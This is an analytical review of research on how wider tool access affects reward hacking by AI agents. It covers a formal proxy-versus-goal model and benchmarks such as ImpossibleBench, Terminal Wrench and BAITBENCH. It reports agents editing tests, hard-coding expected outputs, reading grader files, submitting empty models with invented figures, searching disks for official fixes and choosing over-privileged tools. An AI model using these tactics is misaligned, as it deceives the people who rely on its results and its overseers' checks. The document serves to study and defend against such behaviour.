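Proposition 2 also assumes that covering each dimension takes a minimum amount of resources, but software testers can often try many combinations in one run. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) describes a program with ten on/off settings, where six runs are enough to try every pair of settings in all four combinations. By the paper's formula, ten runs are enough for 100 settings, which form 4,950 pairs. *Partial Covering Arrays* (Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues, 2016) gives a bound showing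 that the number of runs needed grows at most with the logarithm of the number of settings. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) reports from earlier research that software failures typically involve only one or two settings, so testing pairs catches many of them.

Someone still has to judge whether the agent handled each combination well, though, which is easy if the program crashes and much harder if the agent writes a misleading report. On/off settings also don't capture the order in which an agent makes its calls or what it passes between them. So the number of runs may grow slowly while the work of judging them still grows quickly.

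Some dimensions also matter more than others. Suppose the 300 checks on an agent with 100 tools cover the dimensions that make up 95% of the value to the user. Coverage is still only 28%, but the dimensions the agent can neglect make up just 5% of that value. However, developers can check the most important dimensions first only if they have thought of them.

### Whether lower coverage means more distortion

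In the last part of Proposition 2, Wang and Huang infer that as coverage falls, distortion (the gap between the agent's division of effort and the ideal one) grows. They cite Proposition 1 for this step, but Proposition 1 compares the agent with the ideal at a single level of coverage, not across different levels.

In their model, distortion can shrink as coverage falls. With no checks, every dimension gets 1 − λ times its true weight, so the relative weights are correct and the agent divides its effort ideally, like the contractor on a fixed wage.

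In between, the result depends on the rewards. The next table continues the square-root example with λ at 0.5 and shows how much of the best achievable value the user gets. As coverage falls, the reward for each checked dimension stays fixed in the middle column, while in the right-hand column the total reward stays fixed, so the reward for each remaining check rises.

| Share of dimensions checked | Same reward per check | Same total reward |
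|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 95% | 89% |
| 33% | 94% | 82% |
| 10% | 96% | 55% |
| 5% | 98% | 42% |

The right-hand column seems closer to common practice, since an agent that passes all its tests usually gets full marks whether there are three tests or thirty. With rewards set that way, the conclusion of Proposition 2 holds for this example, but it depends on an assumption about rewards that isn't in the axioms.

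Even if distortion grows as tools are added, the user may not be worse off. Distortion is the gap between the actual result and the best possible result with the same tools. This model, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, also leaves out the extra work that new tools make possible.

### One score for everything

Wang and Huang argue that if one judge, human or AI, scores the whole piece of work instead of checking each dimension separately, the agent gets only one dimension of feedback. The score combines all *N* dimensions into a single number, so in their view it controls the agent in one direction and leaves it free in every other.

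But the intended goal in their model, *W*, is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the dimensions. If the score equalled *W*, the agent's weights would equal the true weights, so a single score can guide an agent without distortion. The reply treats *K* as the number of scores the evaluator gives, but in Proposition 1 *K* is the number of dimensions that affect the reward. If a judge notices everything, one score covers all *N* dimensions.

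The score doesn't have to be exact, either. In the square-root example with λ at 0.5, suppose the judge gives half the dimensions 10% too much weight and the other half 10% too little. The user loses about 0.1% of the achievable value, compared with about 6% when an accurate evaluation covers only a third of the dimensions.

Such a judge would be hard to find. It would have to detect damage from a tool call many steps earlier and account for what the user wanted but didn't write down. Its errors would probably not stay at 10%, because an agent that optimises hard may find work that the judge scores far too highly. The objection therefore shows that a single score can work in principle, but in practice someone still has to build a judge that catches enough of these failures.

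Random inspection is another way to avoid checking every dimension. Suppose a developer can carry out only 300 checks on 1,090 known dimensions and picks which ones to check at random after the agent has finished. If the rewards follow the true weights, every dimension has the right relative weight on average, and the agent gains nothing by neglecting any of them. The developer must still know what all the dimensions are and be able to check any one of them.

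Wang and Huang concede that effort on a checked dimension can also improve an unchecked one, as when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence. They expect this to reduce the distortion but not remove it, as long as some unchecked dimensions are imperfectly correlated with all the checked ones. The effect could matter more than they allow. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise find that a commission on the measured task becomes more attractive when that task makes the unmeasured one easier.

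Tools can change how closely two dimensions go together. In the bug example, passing tests went with working code until the agent could edit the tests. Proposition 2 counts the dimensions a tool adds but not the links it breaks, so one permission that breaks a link might do more harm than forty tools that only add dimensions. Wang and Huang discuss agents that make their own evaluation less reliable, but only as a conjecture.

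### The prediction about tool count

Wang and Huang derive a testable prediction that giving the same model more tools should make its work worse on the dimensions that nobody evaluates. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have tested this directly. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) turned part of the theory into software that estimates which dimensions a set of checks neglects, but did not test the prediction.

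In the closest experiment, *GatewayBench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks in customer management, finance and travel, with 0, 500, 1,000 or 1,500 irrelevant tools added. When agents saw the full list of tools, average success fell from 75.3% to 65.3% with GPT-5.1 and from 87.2% to 83.3% with the stronger GPT-5.4. Success did not fall when GPT-5.4 had to search for tools instead of seeing them all.

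These figures measure success only on what the evaluation checked, so they don't test the prediction about unchecked quality. The added tools were also unrelated to the tasks and returned only errors, so they created few of the interactions in the fifth axiom. The drop probably came from the length of the tool list. The average text GPT-5.4 had to process at each turn grew from about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) to 233,000.

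Even one tool can make answers worse for reasons unrelated to evaluation. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions each, with and without a related tool that the questions didn't require. Adding the tool lowered average accuracy from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases, while Grok 4.1 Fast's accuracy didn't fall. A short instruction that tools were optional raised the average to 88%, which suggests that some models had treated the tool as a limit on what they could answer.

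A result in *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) looks more like the predicted pattern. When GPT-4.1 went from two tool servers to four on financial tasks, its success rate rose from 24.5% to 30.2%, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 43.4% to 47.2%. These percentages fit a set of 53 tasks, which would make the increases only three tasks and two tasks. Attackers also caused the harm, so the result is not evidence that the agent neglected unchecked work. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared models with and without tools, rather than models with few and many tools.

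A proper test would add working tools that interact, score the agent on some qualities, and secretly measure others. It would need a comparison group with an equally long list of irrelevant tools, to separate the effect of the evaluation from that of distraction. *ToolMenuBench* (2026) could be a starting point, since it varies which tools an agent sees and records premature actions and calls to the wrong tool. It would count against the prediction if the unscored qualities fell no further behind the scored ones with fifty interacting tools than with ten.

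## Experiments that change an agent's access and hold the task fixed

A direct test of wider access would give an agent the same task twice, changing only one tool or permission, and measure both the proxy and the intended goal. Few published experiments do this. Researchers often change the instructions or the grading along with the access, and many have no reliable measure of the goal. The best evidence so far comes from simulators that compute the true reward as well as the proxy, and from coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating.

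### Finer control in simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, 2022) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. They used four simulators (road traffic, a city's response to COVID, diabetes treatment and the Atari game Riverraid) and nine flawed proxy rewards. They studied what happens as an agent gains optimization power, which they define as "the effective search space of policies the agent has access to". Optimization power depends on the available actions, but also on the size of the model, how long it is trained and what it can observe. A policy that the available actions allow is not part of this search space if the agent can't find it.

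In the traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars. The researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size, and varied that step size without changing the model's size. With a step of 1, for example, the agent can choose −1, 0 or 1. Halving the step adds −0.5 and 0.5, so the larger action set contains the smaller one, as in the formal argument about sets *S* and *T*. As the step shrank, the proxy stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell.

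A developer who watched only the proxy would have noticed nothing. Still, the evidence is a trend in a plot, from one simulator and one model size. The change also gave the agent finer control over cars that could already speed up and brake, but no new tool.

In the COVID simulator, the agent tightens or loosens social distancing rules and sees test results, not true infections. Raising the testing rate gives it better information, which is roughly like extra read access. When the researchers did this, the agent's proxy score stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly. The proxy counted infections and the severity of the rules but left out their political cost. Larger models in this simulator increased that cost by tightening the rules before the public could see much sign of an outbreak, and better information may have had a similar effect.

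In Riverraid, by contrast, the proxy and the true reward rose together because better flying improved both. The proxy rewarded the agent for keeping its plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score, which normally comes from destroying enemies. Larger models steered better, survived much longer and shot less, but they also flew past more checkpoints, which earn points. The exception was a bug, found by some agents, that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the clock runs, so the agent survives without shooting but makes no progress.

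More capable agents ended with a lower true reward on five of the nine proxies. Most of these comparisons varied the model's size and kept its available actions the same, so they are evidence about optimization power in general and only indirectly about tools.

### Full, read-only and hidden tests

Language models allow a closer match to the bug-fixing example, because a researcher can change an agent's permissions without retraining it. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took tasks from two established benchmarks, SWE-bench (real bugs from public software projects) and LiveCodeBench (programming contest problems), and made them impossible. They had a language model alter the tests in one of two ways:

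- In a one-off task, one test expects a wrong answer. If the specification implies that the function should return 4, the test now requires 5.
- In a conflicting task, the original test stays and a copy with a different expected answer joins it, so the same input has to give both 4 and 5.

The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop if a test is wrong, so any pass counts as a cheat. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that both the official fix and a submission that changes nothing fail the altered tests. They dropped 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because one of the two passed. This left 349 tasks of each type. They did not run this check on the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks of each type.

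Even with these instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and 76% of the one-off tasks. The researchers then varied access to the tests, which agents could read and edit by default. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, but it also lowered the agents' success on the original, solvable tasks, presumably because tests contain details that a bug report leaves out. Read-only access restored success on the original tasks and stopped agents from passing by editing tests.

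How much read-only access reduces cheating depends on how a model cheats. Of the four methods that Zhong and colleagues identified, only editing the tests requires write access to them. An agent can also hard-code the answer that a test expects (special-casing), return an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with, or count how often a function has run and give a different answer the second time, which satisfies two contradictory tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, whereas GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of theirs. Read-only access therefore worked best on models like Claude Opus 4.1.

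In the read-only condition, the scorer also restored any test that an agent had modified. That alone would have made such edits useless, so the experiment can't separate the effect of read-only access from the effect of restoring the tests. The near-zero result for hidden tests is partly due to the use of impossible tasks, because an agent that never sees the false answer can match it only by luck or by writing code that accepts almost anything.

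Results from 2026 make the read-only remedy look weaker. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Claude 5.5 models on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks and let them edit the test file. Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. In every case the model fitted its solution to the false test and left no edited test behind, so read-only tests would have prevented none of these cheats. Other current models may differ, since the form of cheating on impossible coding tasks varied by model in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026).

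The overall cheating rate has not reliably fallen with newer models either. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) reran ImpossibleBench on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 and found cheating on 78–100% of the impossible tasks. The same four models cheated at most 2% of the time on EvilGenie, where most problems have an honest solution. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* reports 86% for GPT-5.6 over 120 runs. None of these studies varied access, so they show only how often current models cheat under one access arrangement.

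That arrangement includes the wording of the instructions, which can matter more than any permission. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by replacing a loose prompt with a strict one. On SWE-bench, the rate fell only from 66% to 54%. If an experiment rewrites the prompt when it changes the tools, the new prompt may have caused any change in the results.

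### More tools around the same task

Zhong and colleagues also compared two scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and feedback. The minimal scaffold for LiveCodeBench has no tools. The model reads the tests in its prompt, submits code and learns which tests failed. The full scaffold adds a shell, a Python interpreter, a text editor and a tool for writing down its reasoning, and it puts the tests in a file. Most models, with o3 the main exception, cheated more with the full scaffold, sometimes even though their success on the original tasks fell.

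The full scaffold widens the set of actions available to the model. Without tools, a model can special-case a test but can't edit the test file. However, the full scaffold also allows 25 turns instead of 10 and has longer instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tool access.

On SWE-bench, both scaffolds allow 50 turns and give the agent a shell. The full scaffold adds separate tools for Python and editing. Agents solved more of the original tasks with it and cheated more on the impossible ones. The extra tools gave the agents almost no new abilities, since an agent with a shell can already run Python and edit any file it has permission to change. If the tools caused these increases, they did so by making some actions easier or more likely. That would be a change in propensity, which a developer who listed only what the agent can reach would not have predicted.

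Zhong and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, though they did not test this. Models mostly learn to do coding tasks in scaffolds with tools, so a familiar set of tools may bring out habits that earned rewards in training. If so, the same tools would have less effect on a model with a different training history, and the effect could vanish or reverse in later models.

A smaller experiment kept the tools fixed and allowed more attempts. When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, average success on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and cheating on the conflicting tasks rose from 33% to 38%. This fits the earlier point that taking more actions lets an agent optimise harder, even with nothing new to alter. We can't subtract one increase from the other, because real work contains few impossible tasks.

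Yu and colleagues compared agents that could act with models that could only respond in text. They asked Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B to make bank transfers under a limit of $1,000 per transaction, with a rule against splitting larger sums. With a transfer tool, Llama broke the rules on 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguously worded ones. There is no directly comparable rate without the tool, because the models couldn't make any transfers.

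The models' recommendations without tools are a fairer comparison. Llama never recommended breaking the rules. Mistral recommended it in 18% of requests that needed some arithmetic, and broke the rules in 57% of them when it had the tool. For requests presented as emergencies, both rates were 18%. So for these models, a refusal in conversation was poor evidence of restraint with tools, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the request. Both models are old and weak by the standards of late 2026.

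### An honest way out

Some additions to the action set reduce cheating. In the main ImpossibleBench runs, agents were told to stop if they recognised a contradictory test, but the scaffold kept returning the failed tests and prompting another attempt. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by submitting a phrase that flags the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Success on the original tasks fell only slightly.

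The experiment removed no tool or permission, so every way of cheating remained available. The agent in the bug-fixing example, which always picks the highest test score, would have ignored the new option because flagging a task earns no passing tests. GPT-5 and o3 evidently do not choose that way. Much of their cheating seems to have happened because they had to submit something and no honest submission could pass.

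The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. One possible reason is that a model reports a test only if it identifies the test as wrong. In one transcript, Opus 4.1 treated an incorrect test as a requirement for compatibility with older software and wrote code to match it.

Part of the fall may also have occurred because flagging a task ended the run at once, so an agent that flagged early had no chance to cheat later. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) avoided this problem by letting agents continue after filing a report. She gave eight models from 2026 nine EvilGenie programming problems with defective tests or checking code. Each problem had a correct solution, but the defective checks could reject it. She varied whether agents had a tool for reporting defects and whether they had a written policy that forbade hard-coded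 answers and edits to the tests. A further group got only a short instruction in the prompt. Each row of the table covers 360 runs.

| What the agents received | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither tool nor policy | 23.6% |
| Short instruction against cheating | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and written policy | 5.3% |

Agents filed 154 reports and also cheated in only two of those runs. The share of problems solved was about the same with neither measure (50.6%) as with both (52.5%), so the agents were not just giving up.

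The tool's contribution is hard to isolate. The prompt that introduced it also included the advice that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests", and a short instruction with no tool worked almost as well. Agents in every condition could also have used their final answer to mention a defect, but they seldom did. The clearest evidence for the tool is that it lowered the rate from 9.7% to 5.3% among agents that already had the policy. As Gomez points out, a neutral description of the tool would separate the effect of the new option from the effect of the advice to use it.

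The effect also varied by model. With the tool alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated at a higher rate than the baseline, 28.9%. With both measures, six of the eight models never cheated, and all 19 remaining cases came from two Gemini models. Fifteen of these involved edits to test files, which a read-only permission could have blocked, so adding an option and withholding a permission can work together.

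The study contains one accidental comparison of tools. Three OpenAI models ran without a text editor and made only 1 of the 95 edits to test files. They could still have edited the tests through a shell, so this might be another case in which convenience affects behaviour. But the difference may instead come from the models, because OpenAI's models also preferred special-casing to test edits on ImpossibleBench's one-off tasks, where they did have an editor.

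Giving an agent a way to hand off a task can also lead it to abandon work it could have finished. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) compares coding agents with and without an escalation tool when faults in the environment interrupt a repair. It counts premature handoffs as well as useless persistence and unsafe requests. This is the right way to evaluate such a tool, because an agent could avoid cheating by handing off every task.

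### Withheld files and better grading

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, studied tasks that agents could solve honestly, whereas impossible tasks show what an agent does when honest work can't succeed. He gave 13 models a shell, a Python interpreter and file access, and had them process data, search logs, speed up programs and reconstruct damaged datasets. A grader outside the agent's environment recomputed the answers, and a separate set of rules searched the activity log for shortcuts, so a run could count as both correct and an exploit.

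In one task, the agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the folder, found a file of precomputed identifiers left for the grader, and copied them in two calls. The identifiers were right, so, as with a recovered bug fix, whether this is a failure depends on what the user wanted. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, found that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

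Withholding files would stop the first exploit. Stopping the second requires a better check, because an agent that has to submit a model and a report must be able to write both files. Thaman tested four defences, separately and together. The middle column roughly classifies what each defence changes.

| Defence | What it changes | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.5% |
| Reduced file access | access | 4.1% |
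| Randomised intermediate outputs | mostly grading | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | grading | 4.4% |
| Hardened evaluation boundaries | access and grading | 3.8% |
| All four | access and grading | 0.8% |

Task success was 82.8% with all four and 83.2% without them, a difference well within chance. Success could have dropped by nearly 6 points if every exploit had earned credit and no honest work had replaced it, so the agents seem to have done the work honestly when the exploits were unavailable.

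Reduced file access removes the grader's data and makes the folder with the task's inputs read-only. This restriction alone cut exploits by 37%. Some of that reduction follows by definition, since an agent can't misuse a file that has been removed. But the use of leaked information made up only 24% of exploits overall, so the restriction probably stopped other kinds too, such as tampering with files in the task folder.

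The largest single reduction, 42%, came from hardened boundaries. This defence narrows the agent's access by write-protecting the grading software and the task description. It also improves the grading by moving the grader outside the agent's environment and rejecting output that doesn't exactly match the required format. The published figures don't separate the effects of these changes.

These results also don't show whether restricting file access is still useful once the grading is good. Separately, the four defences removed 2.4, 1.3, 2.1 and 2.7 percentage points. These add up to 8.5 points, more than the 5.7 they removed together, so some exploits must have been vulnerable to more than one defence. The three defences other than restricted file access add up to 6.1 points, which could in principle cover the whole reduction. A run with those three and ordinary file access would show whether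 the restriction adds anything.

The restrictions in Thaman's benchmark barely impaired honest work compared with hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench. The likely reason is that honest work didn't use the withheld files, whereas a programmer can learn something from a visible test about what the code should do. Removing a leaked answer key therefore doesn't hinder honest work the way removing the tests does.

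*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a cleaner way to isolate read access. The public environments for SWE-Bench-Pro, another set of software tasks, may still contain project history from after the bug was fixed. The method runs agents in the original environment and in a copy with the same working files but no later history. Tools and tests stay the same, so a lower pass rate in the copy, beyond ordinary variation, would mean that agents had been using the later history. The difference would measure how much they gained from the leak, but it would not detect agents that looked at the history and found nothing useful.

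That omission matters because agents that can't copy the official fix still tend to look for it. *Coding or Cheating?* blocked the network, removed all later project history and allowed agents only to read files. Nearly every model still tried to recover the official fix on some of the 20 tasks. When the project's history held nothing, some searched temporary folders, the installed packages and the rest of the disk. The study didn't test an open environment for comparison, so we don't know whether sealing the history made these wider searches more common. On a developer's own computer, the same searches could reach credentials and unrelated projects.

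### The same access with harder work

The 13 models Thaman tested had the same tools, but their exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training data as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. The two differ in their later training, which for R1-Zero consisted of reinforcement learning. This difference in training changed the exploit rate more than all four defences did on average.

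Exploit rates also rose for all 13 models on the harder variant of each task, which had more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder variants, compared with 12 on the standard ones. The exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5, although the increase for Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be reliable by itself.

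Thaman argues that agents turn to shortcuts when honest work becomes too laborious by comparison. If so, a tool that makes honest work easier should reduce cheating even though it enlarges the action set, as the debugger might in the bug-fixing example. The benchmark did not test this. Thaman's claim that the opportunities for cheating stayed the same is also uncertain, because the harder variants contain more decoy files, and the reduced file access removes decoys, among other things.

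ImpossibleBench found the opposite relation, with agents cheating more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. The two results are compatible because extra difficulty can't make honest success less likely when a task is already impossible. It does make the code harder to understand, and an agent has to understand some of the code to cheat well.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, in which each step uses the results of the previous one. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately at three and four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. In the data-processing chain, for example, the agent has to report how well its model performs on hidden examples. In the earlier steps, the agent can check its own output. Thaman suggests that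 agents are more likely to take shortcuts when they can't tell whether honest work has succeeded.

This is consistent with the finding that hidden tests cut cheating. Hiding a false test removes the target an agent would cheat to reach. In the longer chains, other shortcuts remained open, such as inventing the output of an earlier step, and honest work became less certain to succeed. Hidden checks may therefore need to be combined with good checks on the earlier steps.

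The explanation is plausible but has little evidence behind it. With five chains per model at each length, an average exploit rate of 8.1% at length five is about five chains out of 65. Length and hidden checks also change together. Chains of much simpler tasks, which Thaman did not build around a hidden fifth step, showed a similar but weaker trend, so length may have its own effect. Moving the hidden check to the third step would separate the two effects.

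The models in both main benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be able to do more with the same access. On matched tasks with planted shortcuts in *CheatBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash found more of the shortcuts than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cheated more often. In Pan and colleagues' terms, the newer models had a larger effective search space with the same action set. A restriction that was sufficient for a 2025 model may leave shortcuts that its successor can find.

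### The number of tools

None of these experiments changes only the number of tools and measures how often an agent separates the proxy from the goal, so the prediction about tool count remains untested. ImpossibleBench's comparison of scaffolds comes closest, but it also changed the instructions. Other studies vary the number of tools but measure something else. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) varied how many candidate tools a model sees for each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time when the length of the list adapted to the request, and 87.1% when it always saw five. When the right tool was on the list but not at the top, the gap was wider, at 76.8% against 60.9%.

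A wrong choice of tool usually harms the proxy and the goal alike, so these figures are evidence about confusion and not about cheating.

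## Whether agents use the wider access they are given

In 2026, researchers measured whether agents could exploit their access and how likely they were to do so. In some studies they told agents to look for shortcuts, and in others they gave agents ordinary tasks with a shortcut or a tool more powerful than they needed available.

### Agents told to look for shortcuts

A terminal benchmark gives an agent a command line in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and a job such as configuring a server or training a small model. A program called a verifier then checks the result. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to pass the checks on 1,860 of these tasks, drawn from five public benchmarks, without doing the intended work. After more than 40,000 attempts, 395 tasks looked exploitable. A second, more thorough round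 confirmed 331, or 18% of the 1,860.

Two later papers from overlapping teams give different shares of exploitable tasks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 out of 1,968 (16%), and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports 409 out of 1,860 (22%). All three papers count 3,632 recorded exploits by the same three models, so they seem to describe the same audit.

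Different denominators account for about one percentage point of the gap. The five benchmarks list 1,968 tasks in total, but 108 of them appear in two benchmarks, which leaves 1,860 distinct tasks. Zhong and colleagues counted each exploitable task once but divided by 1,968. Dividing by 1,860 gives 17%.

The rest of the gap comes from 86 additional exploitable tasks, which neither paper explains. The whole increase is in the benchmarks related to Terminal-Bench, where the count rose from 85 to 171, while the count in the remaining benchmark, SETA, stayed at 238. Counting the shared tasks twice would raise the total in *Terminal Wrench* only from 331 to 348, so duplicates can't account for the increase. The same 3,632 runs can't come from both 323 tasks and 409 tasks, so at least one count must rest on runs or criteria that the papers don't describe. The lower share has better support, since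 Bercovich and colleagues reached a similar figure and broke it down by benchmark. Both shares may understate how many tasks have a shortcut, because a search can miss one.

Most of the exploits needed little special access. In 62% of them, the agent submitted work that passed the checks but contained no real logic, and in 29% it made up the expected output. Withholding permissions would do little to prevent many of these cases, as with the empty model file in Thaman's benchmark. Other exploits depended on what the agent could reach. About 15% involved reading the answers or the code that checked the work, and 12% involved replacing system programs or libraries. The categories overlap.

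An agent's inclinations can affect the result even when it is told to cheat. In the second round, which covered tasks that had already looked exploitable, Claude Opus 4.6 did the work honestly in 42% of its attempts, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus may have been reluctant to cheat, or it may have found the honest route easier. Either way, a count of successful exploits can understate a model's ability to cheat.

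Zeng and colleagues also tested how much access adds to ability. They used 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, could both solve and exploit, and told three stronger models to cheat. In the original tasks, the verifier runs in the agent's own environment. The researchers moved it to a separate sandbox and copied over only the files the agent was supposed to produce. In another condition, they let the agent read the verifier's code but not change it. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded by cheating.

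| Condition | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared environment, code not supplied | 69.9% | 43.5% | 23.2% |
| Separate sandbox, code not supplied | 30.1% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Separate sandbox, code supplied | 96.1% | 89.9% | 78.4% |

Isolation more than halved the success of the two strongest attackers but barely affected Gemini's. It had almost no effect on honest work. Supplying the code then raised success well above its original level for all three models. The last two rows use the same tasks and verifier, so comparing them gives unusually direct evidence that read access alone can give an agent the ability to pass without doing the work. ImpossibleBench similarly found that agents can cheat on tests they can read but not edit. All 102 tasks were known to be exploitable, so the percentages don't apply to terminal tasks in general.

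### Shortcuts that nobody mentions

To study whether agents take shortcuts on similar tasks without being told to look for them, Roth and colleagues planted two, a hidden solution and readable tests, in the 89 tasks of a revised Terminal-Bench. Their software records whether an agent takes either one, but it doesn't detect other shortcuts.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted shortcuts in the data instead. They gave seven agents tables of artificial data and asked them to write programs that predict one column from the others. An agent could score its program on a public test set as often as it liked, and its goal was the best possible score. The researchers then scored the final program on a hidden test set where the shortcut doesn't work. There were three families of tasks:

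- **Entity overlap.** Each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, that shifts the target value by a fixed amount. The public test set has the same entities as the training data, so a program can look up an entity's average. The hidden set has only new entities.
- **Near-duplicates.** Each row in the public test set has near-copies in the training data with the same target value, so a program can copy the answer. The hidden set has no such copies.
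- **No signal.** The labels are coin flips, so an honest program can expect 50% accuracy. A program can do reliably better only by fitting the particular labels in the public test set.

Two AI judges classed, on average, 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for entity overlap, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for tasks with no signal. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (69.4%), Gemini 3 Flash (65.3%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.2%), DeepSeek V4 Pro (55.3%), GPT-5.4 (50.0%) and Kimi K2.5 (20.8%). Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs logged no experiments. Its rate in the others was 46.8%.

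In half the runs, the prompt also included a warning against leakage, duplicates and overlapping entities. The warning lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. Much of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. In a smaller test, asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

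The agents usually noticed the shortcut. For six of the seven, another AI judge found signs of awareness in at least 88% of the runs that both original judges had classed as reward hacking. But the agents did not always question whether the shortcut was legitimate. DeepSeek V4 Pro described it as a successful strategy in 78% of these runs and questioned its validity in 1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 35%.

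Some of these agents may have misjudged what the user wanted. A company that predicts its existing customers' spending would want a program to use each customer's history, and the basic prompt doesn't mention that the program will have to handle new entities. The prompt's sample log also includes an attempt using the average target for each group, which is close to the entity-overlap shortcut, although it is marked as discarded. In addition, the judges' definition covers ordinary optimisation that happens to settle on a flawed measure. The 54.0% rate under an explicit warning is therefore better evidence of a willingness to cheat than the overall 57.1%.

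Prasad and colleagues didn't vary access, and the first two shortcuts required only the training data that honest work also needs. The no-signal tasks are more relevant to permissions. Their public test set included the correct labels, which agents were told to use only through the scoring program. Agents often read the labels anyway and used them to compare candidate models. The judges counted this as reward hacking only if the final program reflected it, so the 16.3% rate understates how often agents used the labels in ways they had been told not to.

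The rate also fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that a legitimate pattern is easier to find in a larger dataset. This would fit the results of the Reward Hacking Benchmark, where agents took more shortcuts as honest work became harder. The entity-overlap tasks didn't follow the trend, perhaps because the lookup remained the easiest way to get a high score.

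Prasad and colleagues describe the benchmark as a proof of concept with three kinds of shortcut in artificial tables, and note that real research data are more varied and offer subtler opportunities. They also caution that each model ran in its own scaffold, so differences in results are hard to attribute entirely to the models. They regard their results as a lower bound on how often agents inflate scores when they can. This claim seems too strong, because planted shortcuts may be easier to find and more rewarding than those in ordinary work.

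### Choosing among tools that all work

An agent can also use access it doesn't need when it has no score to inflate. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios with six tools each. Three tools have lower privileges and three have higher ones, and any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent can submit an ordinary enrolment request or use an administrator's tool that forces the entry through.

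A tool counted as sufficient if it could fulfil the user's request by itself. Two language models assessed this from the tool's description and had to give the same answer. Human reviewers then discarded scenarios in which a lower-privilege tool was insufficient or only a higher-privilege tool was sufficient.

The first call to each lower-privilege tool fails with a temporary error, such as an unavailable service, and the second call succeeds. The higher-privilege tools always work on the first call. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool within five turns and before it had tried all three lower-privilege tools.

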